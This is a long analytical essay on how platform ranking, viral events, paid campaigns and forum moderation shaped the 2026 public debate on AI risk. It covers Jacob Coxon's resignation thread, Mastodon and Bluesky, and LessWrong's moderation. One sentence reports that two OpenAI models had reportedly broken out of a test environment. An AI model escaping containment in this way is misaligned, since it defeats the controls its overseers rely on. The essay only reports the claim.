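The researchers attribute the simulation's results to a feedback loop. People repost what provokes them, the reposts bring the original posters new followers, and those followers make the posters' later posts more visible. The researchers conclude that changing the algorithm won't be enough. But following and reposting are also design features, so the simulation suggests only that adjusting the ranking has limited effects while the rest of the platform stays the same, not that people matter more than design.

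Larooij and Törnberg describe their basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a crude form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is a fairer test, and segregation persisted there too. They also treat their results as upper limits on what the changes could achieve in reality. That seems too strong for the changes to ranking, which affected only five of the ten posts in a timeline. They measured who followed and reposted whom, so the results don't show whether any change made the users ruder or their arguments better.

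A language model is also a questionable substitute for a person, for reasons Larooij and Törnberg give in a separate review of such simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Models often exaggerate stereotypes when they impersonate members of a group. A model playing a Texas Republican might therefore follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Texan would, which would inflate the simulated segregation. A model may also reproduce patterns from its training text, which probably includes a lot about echo chambers. Nobody can reliably trace why a model made a particular choice. The main patterns also appeared with two other models, but those may share the same faults.

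The obvious way to check a simulation is to compare its results with those from real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes 13,835 simulated users who saw real posts from X. When the researchers added verified news to the feed, the effect was in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans. Ranking mattered in this simulation, because moving news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or celebrity endorsements did. Getting people to notice news is probably much easier than getting them to follow their opponents, so the two simulations don't necessarily conflict.

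### Jacob Coxon's resignation thread

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. In seven posts he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

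Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the danger keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also suggested that a solution might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

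The thread passed 100 million views within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports that the thread had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by September 13. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports 173 million views on September 25, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. One user can see a post several times, so these figures overstate the number of people who saw the thread.

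Similar warnings had spread much less. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the thread with two earlier resignations over safety. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the announcement got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in 48 hours.

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Critics took this as proof of a planned campaign. Lambert (2026) calls it "opportunistic media coordination" in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, and suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to help spread the news, which Lambert considers normal practice. Lambert, who thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, also believes that Coxon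 was sincere and that nobody expected the thread to spread so far.

The replies from inside the companies were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". On September 13 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, Amodei had expressed many of the same worries but rejected a halt to training.

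This exchange meets part of the standard for productive disagreement. Coxon and Amodei largely agreed about the danger, and readers could see that they disagreed about whether a company that believes in it should keep building AI. Only part of the exchange took place on X, because Amodei set out his position in an essay and a television interview. Hubinger and Benton replied on X, where other users were attacking Coxon personally.

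Politicians reacted quickly. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the American public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. This rise in attention doesn't show that people became more convinced of the risk or understood the arguments for it better.

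### The attacks on people who warn about AI

The attacks came from several sources. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fear was real but presented him as a long-time "doomer" who had entered the industry and then chosen when to act. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of AI safety. The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in the newsletter piece *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, blamed billionaires who profit from panic. Donald Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

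Johnston tried to work out who was behind the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine existed before Coxon resigned, and each rose sharply afterwards.

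Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names two advocacy groups with industry ties, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known industry links, and by a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

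Johnston is a critic of the industry. He runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where the analysis appeared. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the data can't show what share of the whole debate came from them, or whether safety advocates behaved similarly.

The counts also don't prove coordination. If dozens of people who dislike AI regulation read the same viral thread, they will post more at the same time, even if they never speak to each other. Evidence of coordination would be shared instructions, payments, or identical wording from accounts that claim to be independent.

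Some of the nine lines are ordinary arguments that people can debate on their merits, such as the claim that existing liability law can do the job of new regulation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) combines the two kinds of criticism. It objects to METR because of its chief executive's views on open borders, which have no bearing on whether its tests are any good. But it also raises concerns about giving power over AI companies to outside evaluators with ties to industry and government, and supporters of regulation should answer those concerns.

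### Money on both sides

Better evidence of an organised campaign came in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) reports that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The report has the same publisher as Johnston's analysis and does not prove payment in every case.

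Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's founders also funded, did not respond when The Intercept asked about its election spending. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), the network holds that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. People can hold these opinions sincerely and still pay others to repeat them.

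Safety advocates pay for messages too. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is creating our AI anxiety?", 2026) describes $8 million of advertising by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The advertisements included mothers talking about children who had died by suicide, so they concerned present harm rather than extinction. A public relations firm was also recruiting builders, teachers and parents to spread the message. On the other side, Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for an optimistic post. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in September that an agency had offered her money to warn, from a prewritten script, that AI would destroy humanity. She refused, and the agency would not name its client.

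Coxon faced a related accusation. The news outlet Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said a public relations firm with AI safety clients was booking his interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. Even if the sources are right, help with interviews doesn't explain why Anthropic's own staff agreed with him.

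Both sides also spend heavily on elections. In July, the safety group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic backs Public First. Gage counts $72.3 million spent in 2026 by AI-focused super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Groups on the technology industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour AI safety or oppose big technology companies spent $44.4 million. These figures exclude paid posts by influencers, so they don't show which side spent more on public debate as a whole.

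Much of the election money didn't pay for arguments about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either without learning that AI was the donors' concern.

Money may also have less influence than either side fears. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost the primary, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped raise the issue.

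*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* examines an earlier campaign, in which Russian accounts targeted American voters in 2016. The accounts reached people millions of times, but the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They also note that most research on ordinary election campaigns finds minimal effects. These findings count against the view that organised campaigns matter more than design. They give reason to doubt that paid posts change attitudes, just as the Facebook experiments give reason to doubt that feeds do. Campaigns might still affect the tone of a debate or scare people out of it, which the research on voting didn't test.

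### Did ranking or events make the thread spread?

Ranking very probably helped Coxon's thread spread. X's default feed could show it to people who had never heard of him, and the ranking formula rewards likes and reposts, which the thread drew in huge numbers. The thread had about one repost per 1,000 views, while Sharma's announcement had about one per 200. One would expect a lower rate if the feed was showing Coxon's thread to strangers, but also if a few very large accounts had shared it or many readers had come from news sites.

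The difference in views between Coxon's and Sharma's announcements is harder to explain by ranking alone. Both researchers left Anthropic over safety and announced it on X after the platform released its new Grok-based ranking system in January 2026, yet Coxon's thread got roughly 170 times as many views. X may have adjusted its formula in between, and Coxon made a more specific accusation, but these differences seem too small to account for most of the gap.

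Events and elites explain the debate better than platform design does. Lichtenberg recounts that two OpenAI models had reportedly broken out of a test environment by July, and that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking Washington to back ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that the events of 2026 later dried out. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, similarly argues that the message was old but the audience had become frightened enough to believe it.

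In paddo's view, the replies from Anthropic and OpenAI staff were decisive because they turned one person's claim into something closer to an admission by the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold an opinion start to voice it once they see others do so. Hubinger had replied by the next morning, early enough that the reply could have helped the thread spread.

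The two explanations are compatible. Events and elites can explain why this thread took off when earlier ones didn't, and ranking can explain how it went from a strong start to 173 million views. X's public view counts don't show how many views came from the ranked feed and how many came from reposts, searches or links, so outsiders can't estimate how many views the thread would have had on a chronological feed.

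The backlash probably depended less on ranking, at least among its most powerful figures. When a president calls fear of AI a hoax, journalists report it regardless of how X ranks posts. Smaller accounts rely much more on the feed to find an audience, so a change in ranking might reduce their reach and leave the most powerful people in the debate with about as large an audience as before.

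## The view that users should run their own networks

X's owners can change what everyone on the site sees, as they did when they reduced the weight of replies in its ranking formula. Advocates of decentralised networks object to that power more than to any particular formula. They want users, or services that users pick, to control ranking and moderation. People who wanted a slower or more polite argument about AI risk could then set up ranking and moderation to suit it without a company's permission.

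The evidence comes mainly from Mastodon and Bluesky, which both grew as people left Twitter. It is mostly observational and concerns politics in general. It covers tone, political balance and attention, but not whether people give reasons for their views.

### The case against a single owner

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, wants social media to work more like email. Email runs on a protocol, a set of technical rules that anyone can build on, so people with different providers can write to each other and each provider runs its own spam filter. In Techdirt's *Protocols, Not Platforms*, a summary of a longer essay, Masnick argues that a return to open protocols would solve many of the internet's problems and create real competition. Masnick (2019) recounts in *The case for a technical free speech fix* that Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited the essay when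 announcing Bluesky, a team that would explore rebuilding Twitter around a protocol.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama would keep the big platforms but move some of their decisions to "middleware", third-party software that sits between the user and the platform and does the ranking or moderation. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, he says that large private companies have neither the ability nor the legitimacy to decide what to amplify or suppress. In *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* (2023), he makes clear that he doesn't trust the state with the job either. Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* quotes him and two colleagues comparing the platforms' power to a loaded weapon on a table. The people sitting nearest may never fire it, but someone worse could pick it up, so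 the argument doesn't depend on showing that today's owners behave badly.

The worry about platform owners' control over debate seems stronger for AI risk than for most subjects, because the owners of X, Facebook and YouTube also build AI models. They decide how widely their sites show calls to halt AI development. This is a conflict of interest, even if none of them has ever abused their position.

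Middleware would let readers combine services, such as one organisation's ranking with another's moderation. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions a fact-checking layer from a trusted news source and a family-friendly version of an unfiltered feed. It also relays the argument that governments find it easier to suppress speech when a handful of companies do all the moderating.

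### How a post travels on Mastodon

Suppose Ana, who has an account on a Mastodon server for programmers, writes, "There is a real chance that advanced AI kills everyone, because developers can't check what goals a model has learned."

1. Ana's server stores the post and sends it to other servers where she has followers, using a shared protocol named ActivityPub.
2. Followers see the post in chronological order and can repost it to their own followers. Other people on Ana's server can also find it, but a stranger on another server may never come across it unless someone they follow reposts it.
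3. If a reader on another server reports the post, only the administrators of Ana's server can delete it or warn her.
4. The reader's own administrators can try to persuade Ana's administrators, ignore the problem, filter posts from Ana's server, or block that server completely.

Blocking a server, or "defederation", cuts all contact between its members and those of the server that blocks it. On Mastodon, it also deletes the follows between them. If the administrator of another server got tired of arguments about extinction and blocked Ana's server, every programmer on Ana's server would lose their followers on the other one, including programmers who had never mentioned AI.

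Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, estimated how blocks between servers affect the people they separate. They examined 214 blocks from 2021 and 2022 on Mastodon and Pleroma, a compatible network. They compared accounts that had replied to someone on the other side of a block with similar accounts that no block had affected. The 258 accounts on blocked servers posted about 21% less afterwards, while the 150 accounts on the blocking servers showed no clear change. Toxicity didn't detectably change on either side.

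Blocking therefore seems to protect a server's members without driving them away, but it doesn't improve the behavior of the blocked server's members. That isn't surprising, since they often get no explanation. The results may not hold for the most notorious servers, because the researchers left out accounts that were affected by blocks on several different days.

### How a post travels on Bluesky

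Bluesky splits the work into separate services, and outsiders can run most of them. If Ana posts the same sentence there, this happens:

1. **Hosting.** A data server stores the post. Anyone can run one, but Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024.
2. **Labelling.** Labelling services attach tags such as "spam" to posts or accounts, sometimes after users report them. As *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) explains, anyone can start such a service and users choose which ones to follow. A critic of AI safety could label Ana's post "AI hype", and only that critic's subscribers would see the label.
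3. **Ranking.** When a reader opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the reader's identifier to the feed maker's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026), an account of a feed for academic papers, notes that Bluesky puts no constraints on this list. One feed might put Ana's post at the top because it contains the words "advanced AI", while another might collect it to make fun of it. Ana might not know about either feed.
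4. **Display.** The app shows the post, hides it or covers it with a warning, depending on the labelling service's recommendation and the reader's settings.

| Who can... | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| promote the post? | Anyone who reposts it | Anyone who reposts it, any feed maker, and Bluesky through its own "Discover" feed |
| label it? | Ana, by adding a content warning | Any labelling service, for its subscribers |
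| hide it from some readers? | Each reader, and each server's administrators for their own members | Each reader, the labelling services that reader uses, and feed makers within their own feeds |
| remove it for everyone? | The administrators of Ana's server | Bluesky, within its own app |

Bluesky the company keeps a good deal of power in this arrangement. Its official labelling service covers every account by default. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) also describes labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which the company runs to meet legal demands. These services apply automatically to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't change the services' settings. So far only the German, Turkish and Brazilian services have issued labels. Governments may find it harder to apply pressure when services are separate, but they can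 still pressure the company that runs the main app.

### Who makes the feeds

In 2021, Daphne Keller, a Stanford colleague of Fukuyama's who likes the idea of middleware, listed four unsolved problems with it in *The Future of Platform Power*. Outsiders would have to process huge amounts of platform data, someone would have to pay them, someone would have to cover the cost of curation, and users' friends would need their privacy protected. Money is still a problem, but Bluesky has gone a long way towards solving the data-processing problem. One feed maker told Zhou and colleagues that their feed had served a million people at once during major events.

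Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed makers and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 custom feeds in January 2026. Nearly all the makers they interviewed relied on simple rules, such as matching keywords or using a list of approved accounts. Some set a rule once and left it alone. Others looked after a community, and one of them compared the role to that of a librarian who keeps people from shouting and puts the books back.

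Most custom feeds on Bluesky reach very few people. Bluesky doesn't publish subscriber numbers, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had liked each feed. About 44% of feeds had no likes. The median for the rest was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Several feed makers complained that new users don't know custom feeds exist, and one had sent thousands of messages to promote a feed.

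The work is almost entirely unpaid. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds said donations no longer covered server costs. One of the largest news feeds earned its maker an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year, about half of which the maker gave away. A feed about AI risk that depended on one volunteer could easily disappear when that person lost interest.

Readers also have little protection if a feed's topic or owner changes. One maker turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned, and another pointed out that a buyer could take over a feed without anyone knowing. This matters for AI risk because groups on both sides of the debate already pay people to spread their messages, and a trusted feed about AI would be tempting for them to buy.

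Shortly before Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, a personalized feed named "For You" became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. Many people who were free to choose their ranking rules apparently wanted something close to what the large platforms had offered. Advocates of user-run networks can fairly answer that these readers chose the feed and can drop it whenever they like.

### Are these networks calmer?

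Judging by the available figures, posts on both networks seem fairly polite. In *Analyzing Toxic Behavior and Its Impact on the Mastodon Community*, Kamburugamuwa and Scrivner (2026) scored the toxicity of English posts from ten Mastodon servers over three days in May 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was below 0.2 on at least nine of the ten servers.

This is weak evidence. The text describes about a million posts from 25,777 users, but the server-by-server counts add up to roughly 70,000 posts from 10,000 users. The highest average is given as 0.214 in one place and 0.175 in another. The figures also include no comparison with X, so they don't show that Mastodon is calmer than the site its users left.

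*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) likewise found little toxicity in the two months around Bluesky's public launch in February 2024. But it also found that Bluesky's users mostly leaned left, so they may have been polite because they had few political opponents there.

Mehmetcik (2026), in *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades*, looked at attention instead of tone. Mehmetcik collected 1,386 posts from X and 8,505 from Bluesky that responded to Donald Trump's statements about the 2026 Iran war, and sorted them by event into three groups. On X, 71.6% of the posts were about the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bluesky posts were mostly about the other two events, in roughly equal shares. Mehmetcik concludes that X's design let one story crowd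 out the rest, while Bluesky's design and its academic, left-leaning users produced a more varied discussion.

If this were right, a debate about AI might also cover more ground on Bluesky, with less fixation on whichever warning went viral that week. But the comparison treats the two sites differently. Mehmetcik kept every repost from X and removed posts with duplicate text from Bluesky. Copies of a single post make up 773 of the 1,386 posts from X, and all of them concern Khamenei. Counting that post once changes the picture completely:

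| Event | X, as published | X, counting the repeated post once | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of Khamenei | 71.6% | 35.8% | 3.9% |
| Ultimatum over the Strait of Hormuz | 14.1% | 31.9% | 50.8% |
| Naval fighting | 14.3% | 32.2% | 45.3% |

On this count, attention was spread more evenly on X than on Bluesky. Reposts are a form of attention, so they could reasonably be included, but only if both sites are treated the same way. Mehmetcik also ran one search per event on X but twenty on Bluesky, one for each of Trump's most-shared posts, so an event that Trump posted about more often could bring in more results there. On both sites, Mehmetcik counted any post that mentioned neither Khamenei nor the strait as naval by default. The study gives very little reason to believe that Bluesky spreads attention more widely.

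### People sort themselves when they move

The main objection to decentralised networks is that people choose them partly for political reasons, so a calmer network may also have a narrower range of political views. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the US elections of 2020 and 2024. Left and centre-left sources fell from 64% of links on Twitter in 2020 to 44% on X in 2024. The sources that got the most engagement on Bluesky in 2024 were more similar to Twitter's top sources in 2020 than X's top sources were.

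Few users seem to have changed their political leaning. Of the 6,786 Twitter users that Di Martino and colleagues could follow across both elections, 96% of those who leaned left in 2020 still did in 2024, as did 87% of those who leaned right. The combined political spread of X and Bluesky users in 2024 looks roughly like that of Twitter users in 2020. One divided network seems to have split into two more uniform ones, though the researchers don't claim to have shown what caused this.

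In *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky* (2025), Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues show how one-sided the result can be. They recorded activity on Bluesky from December 2024 to May 2025 and had a language model judge each user's position from up to ten posts. On the Trump administration, 82% of users were opposed, 17% neutral and 1% in favour. The minority side was no larger on Elon Musk, Russia and Ukraine, or Israel and Palestine.

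These four topics also had the highest polarization scores. The score compares how densely people repost within their own camp with how densely they repost across camps, so it can be high even if one camp is tiny, as long as the other ignores it. Salloum and colleagues only spot-checked the model's classifications, and it tended to label bare headlines as neutral. Opinion on AI looked less lopsided, with 72% of users neutral, so the political pattern may not hold for AI risk. If it did, people who fear extinction and people who call that fear a distraction could each have a pleasant network where nobody raised a serious objection.

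Moving also breaks up existing conversations. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) studied 19,919 people who advertised a Mastodon account on their Twitter profile. Among those who joined Mastodon after Musk's takeover of Twitter, the average person had about 15 connections to others in the group on Twitter and 9 on Mastodon. The group formed 278 communities on Twitter and 1,141 on Mastodon. Most of these people kept using Twitter. The sample leaves out anyone who had already deleted their Twitter account, so it probably understates how many left for good.

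Moderation also varies from server to server. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (Légitime and Suresh, 2026) describes a federated network as still centralised at the level of each server. Users swap one distant owner for a local administrator, who is often a volunteer and may be fair, lazy or partisan. One server could remove a post of Ana's that another would welcome.

### How advocates reply

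Advocates can point out that users also sort themselves by politics on centralised platforms. Truth Social has a single owner, and Di Martino and colleagues found that its users lean heavily to the far right. People who dislike each other's politics will probably separate even without decentralised protocols.

Fukuyama's version of middleware also wouldn't require anyone to move. If X let outsiders supply its ranking, an accelerationist and someone who fears extinction could read different feeds and still reply to each other on the same site. But few large platforms have opened up in this way, and readers might pick feeds that leave their opponents out. When Milli and colleagues built timelines from the tweets people said they wanted, posts from the other political side largely disappeared.

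Fukuyama (2021) writes in *The Future of Platform Power* that several critics argued middleware wouldn't stem toxic content and might make it worse, but that the central purpose of his group's proposal was to reduce the platforms' power over political speech. By that standard, middleware hasn't failed if people freely choose toxic feeds. This is the advocates' best reply on toxicity, but in making it they largely concede that middleware may not make arguments any better.

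The practical problems look easier to fix. Bluesky has begun to share with feed makers the detailed data on user reactions that it uses for its own Discover feed, and it is testing an AI tool that helps people build feeds. Small reach also matters less for a specialist subject, since a feed that a few hundred AI researchers and officials read every day could be very useful. Anyone could publish a feed that favours reasoned posts about AI risk and find out whether people want to read it.

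## The view that careful debate needs selective, moderated forums

Custom feeds let readers choose what to read, but they don't affect who writes. The people who run LessWrong and the EA Forum think careful debate depends on choosing the writers too. In their view, a subject as hard as AI catastrophe needs a forum where moderators reject weak contributions and respected members have more influence over what others see.

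Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and much of the argument that powerful AI could wipe out humanity took shape there. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and authors can easily publish the same post on both sites. Discussion of AI risk on both sites is mostly about catastrophe and extinction, though members also discuss present harms.

There is little evidence for this view. Nobody has published a controlled test of any method the two sites use, so its support comes from moderators' accounts, members' complaints and a few observational counts. The EA Forum came close to a test in 2022, when its staff planned to try a new voting system on volunteers' posts first. The trial went slowly, and they switched the system on everywhere.

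### Screening new members

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, many people were joining LessWrong to talk about AI without knowing the site's standards of reasoning. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) announced that moderators would hide new users' comments until they had approved them. New users would also need a little karma, their running total of votes from other members, before they could vote. *Forum update new features December 2020* (2020) says the EA Forum already hid new users' posts until a moderator had reviewed the user, mainly to stop spam.

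The LessWrong announcement compares the site to a university, which has a place for beginners as well as professors but doesn't admit everyone. This selectivity rests on Yudkowsky's older argument that anyone can join or leave an online community, so if moderators wait until bad behaviour is undeniable, the good members will already have left.

The site holds posts about AI to a higher standard because there are so many of them. In the discussion under the announcement, a moderator advised people whose posts on AI didn't meet the standard to read for about 16 hours, think for about four, then try again. People who argue that fear of AI is absurd have to engage with the existing arguments, since the site has already received many such posts.

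*LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) treats screening as a sorting task in which the right standard depends on how many new people arrive. Suppose moderators misjudge 5% of good posts and 5% of bad ones. If ten of each arrive in a week, about 5% of the posts they accept will be bad. If the number of bad posts rises to 100, about a third will be. To restore the earlier quality, the moderators have to reject more borderline posts, including some good ones.

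A moderator who expects AI to cause human extinction may judge sceptical posts to be badly reasoned because their conclusions look wrong. LessWrong's moderators acknowledge this risk and say they try not to reject posts they merely disagree with. They also publish what they reject, usually with a reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) lists the standard reasons, which include "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", muddled reasoning and failure to address earlier discussion of the topic.

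This log is a good safeguard because an outsider could use it to check whether sceptics have to argue better than believers to get in, though nobody seems to have published such an audit. The rule about earlier discussion probably narrows the range of views the most, since a labour economist with a strong objection but no knowledge of LessWrong could easily break it.

### Votes that count for more

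Members of both sites can cast ordinary or strong votes. A strong vote's weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma, so going from 100 to 1,000 karma adds about as much weight as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On the EA Forum, a new user's strong vote counts for about 2, and a very established member's counts for 8 or 9.

Supporters say that people with a lot of karma have shown they can recognise useful writing. Their votes also do much of what paid moderators would otherwise have to do, especially when a scandal brings in a crowd. Critics reply that karma goes to people who comment often and in the forum's usual tone. Those people then decide whose comments do well, and so who gains karma next, even if everyone acts in good faith.

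The weights also favor members who cast strong votes often. A member with 100 points who casts strong votes all day can sway more scores than a member with thousands of points who rarely casts one.

Another weakness, according to LessWrong's head moderator, Oliver Habryka, in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), is that fewer people vote at each step of a long exchange. By about the third level of replies in the disputes he discusses, nearly all the votes come from the moderators and a very small group of highly active users. The original poster mistakes the scores for the opinion of the whole site.

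Habryka hasn't looked at the voting records, which administrators open only to investigate abuse, so this is his impression. If he is right, it affects productive disagreement, because two people usually need several rounds of replies to find the premise on which they differ, and by then only a handful of people are voting on their replies.

### A minority comment under one vote and under two

When a forum has only one kind of vote, readers have to combine their opinion of an argument with their opinion of its conclusion. LessWrong separated the two for comments in June 2022, and the EA Forum followed about two months later. Readers now use one vote to show whether a comment is worth reading, which affects the comment's position and the writer's karma, and another to show whether they agree with it, which affects neither.

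Suppose someone writes on LessWrong, "I think extinction from AI is very unlikely. An AI that wanted power would depend on our factories and power stations for years, which gives us years to notice." Twenty people read it (the numbers here are invented), and each vote counts for 1. Ten of them disagree but respect the argument. If the site has only one kind of vote, these ten are torn: three vote the comment up, four vote it down and three don't vote.

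| Readers | Single vote | Quality vote | Agreement vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 who agree and think it well argued | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 10 who disagree but think it well argued | −1 | +10 | −10 |
| 6 who disagree and think it badly argued | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | −3 | +8 | −12 |

Under the old system, the comment's score ends up below zero, so fewer people read it, and its writer loses karma. It stays prominent under the new system, and everyone can see that most readers think it is wrong.

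Weighted votes can undo this. Of the 20 readers, 14 thought the comment well argued and six thought it badly argued, so its quality score is 8 if every vote counts as 1. If two of those six are established members whose strong votes count for 8 each, the score falls to −6.

The system also depends on the ten readers in the middle row. If they vote on quality as they voted before, the score goes back to −3 despite the second vote. Some LessWrong members expected this. One would have been extremely surprised if the two scores didn't move together for most comments, and another found it hard to tell "well reasoned" from "true" when voting. On the EA Forum, a member wrote that they couldn't imagine wanting more people to see a comment they strongly disagreed with. Other members explained that they had upvoted this member's comment while marking that they disagreed with it.

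Separating votes on quality from votes on agreement is open to reasonable objections even if readers do keep the two apart. When someone asks a factual question, the correct answer should probably come first, and agreement is a decent guide to which answer is correct. One LessWrong author felt like never commenting again after seeing a comment scored up 8 on quality and down 9 on agreement. Both scores are public, so a researcher could measure how often they diverge in threads about AI, though that wouldn't show whether separate votes lead dissenters to write more.

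### Authors' powers and ordinary bans

LessWrong also lets established authors moderate the replies to their own posts, a power it introduced in 2018 with *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. They can delete comments and stop particular users from commenting. The moderators reason that some people are unbearable to one author but harmless to others, so banning them from the whole site would be excessive. A blocked user can still reply in a separate post.

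But far fewer people may read the separate post. Someone who argues for a halt to AI development could block their most persistent critic, and readers might never learn that the critic had an answer. In 2023, the LessWrong moderator Raymond Arnold defended authors' right to block people. He was more worried, though, about blocks on posts that try to change the site's rules of discussion, because the blocked person would have to follow those rules too.

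Site-wide penalties range from warnings to limits on how often someone can comment to bans. Most are uncontroversial. For example, EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* include a six-month ban for trolling and a reminder that a banned person can't return under a new name. The difficult cases involve people who follow most of the rules but still make others want to leave.

### Text written by AI

AI has made screening much harder. In the summer of 2025, a LessWrong moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting claims to have awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot, usually in prose that the chatbot seemed to have written. A colleague counted the posts and found an average closer to eight a day, up from less than one in earlier periods, plus about 80 comments in the latest month. The moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning, and one had the impression that they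 rejected well over half for poor AI-written text.

Chatbots were probably sending some of these people to LessWrong. One member spent 20 minutes asking several models where to publish such a discovery, and every model suggested the site. By early 2026, moderators were seeing fewer claimed awakenings but more reports of machine learning experiments that looked plausible at first glance. The moderators disagreed about some of these reports because they were hard to judge.

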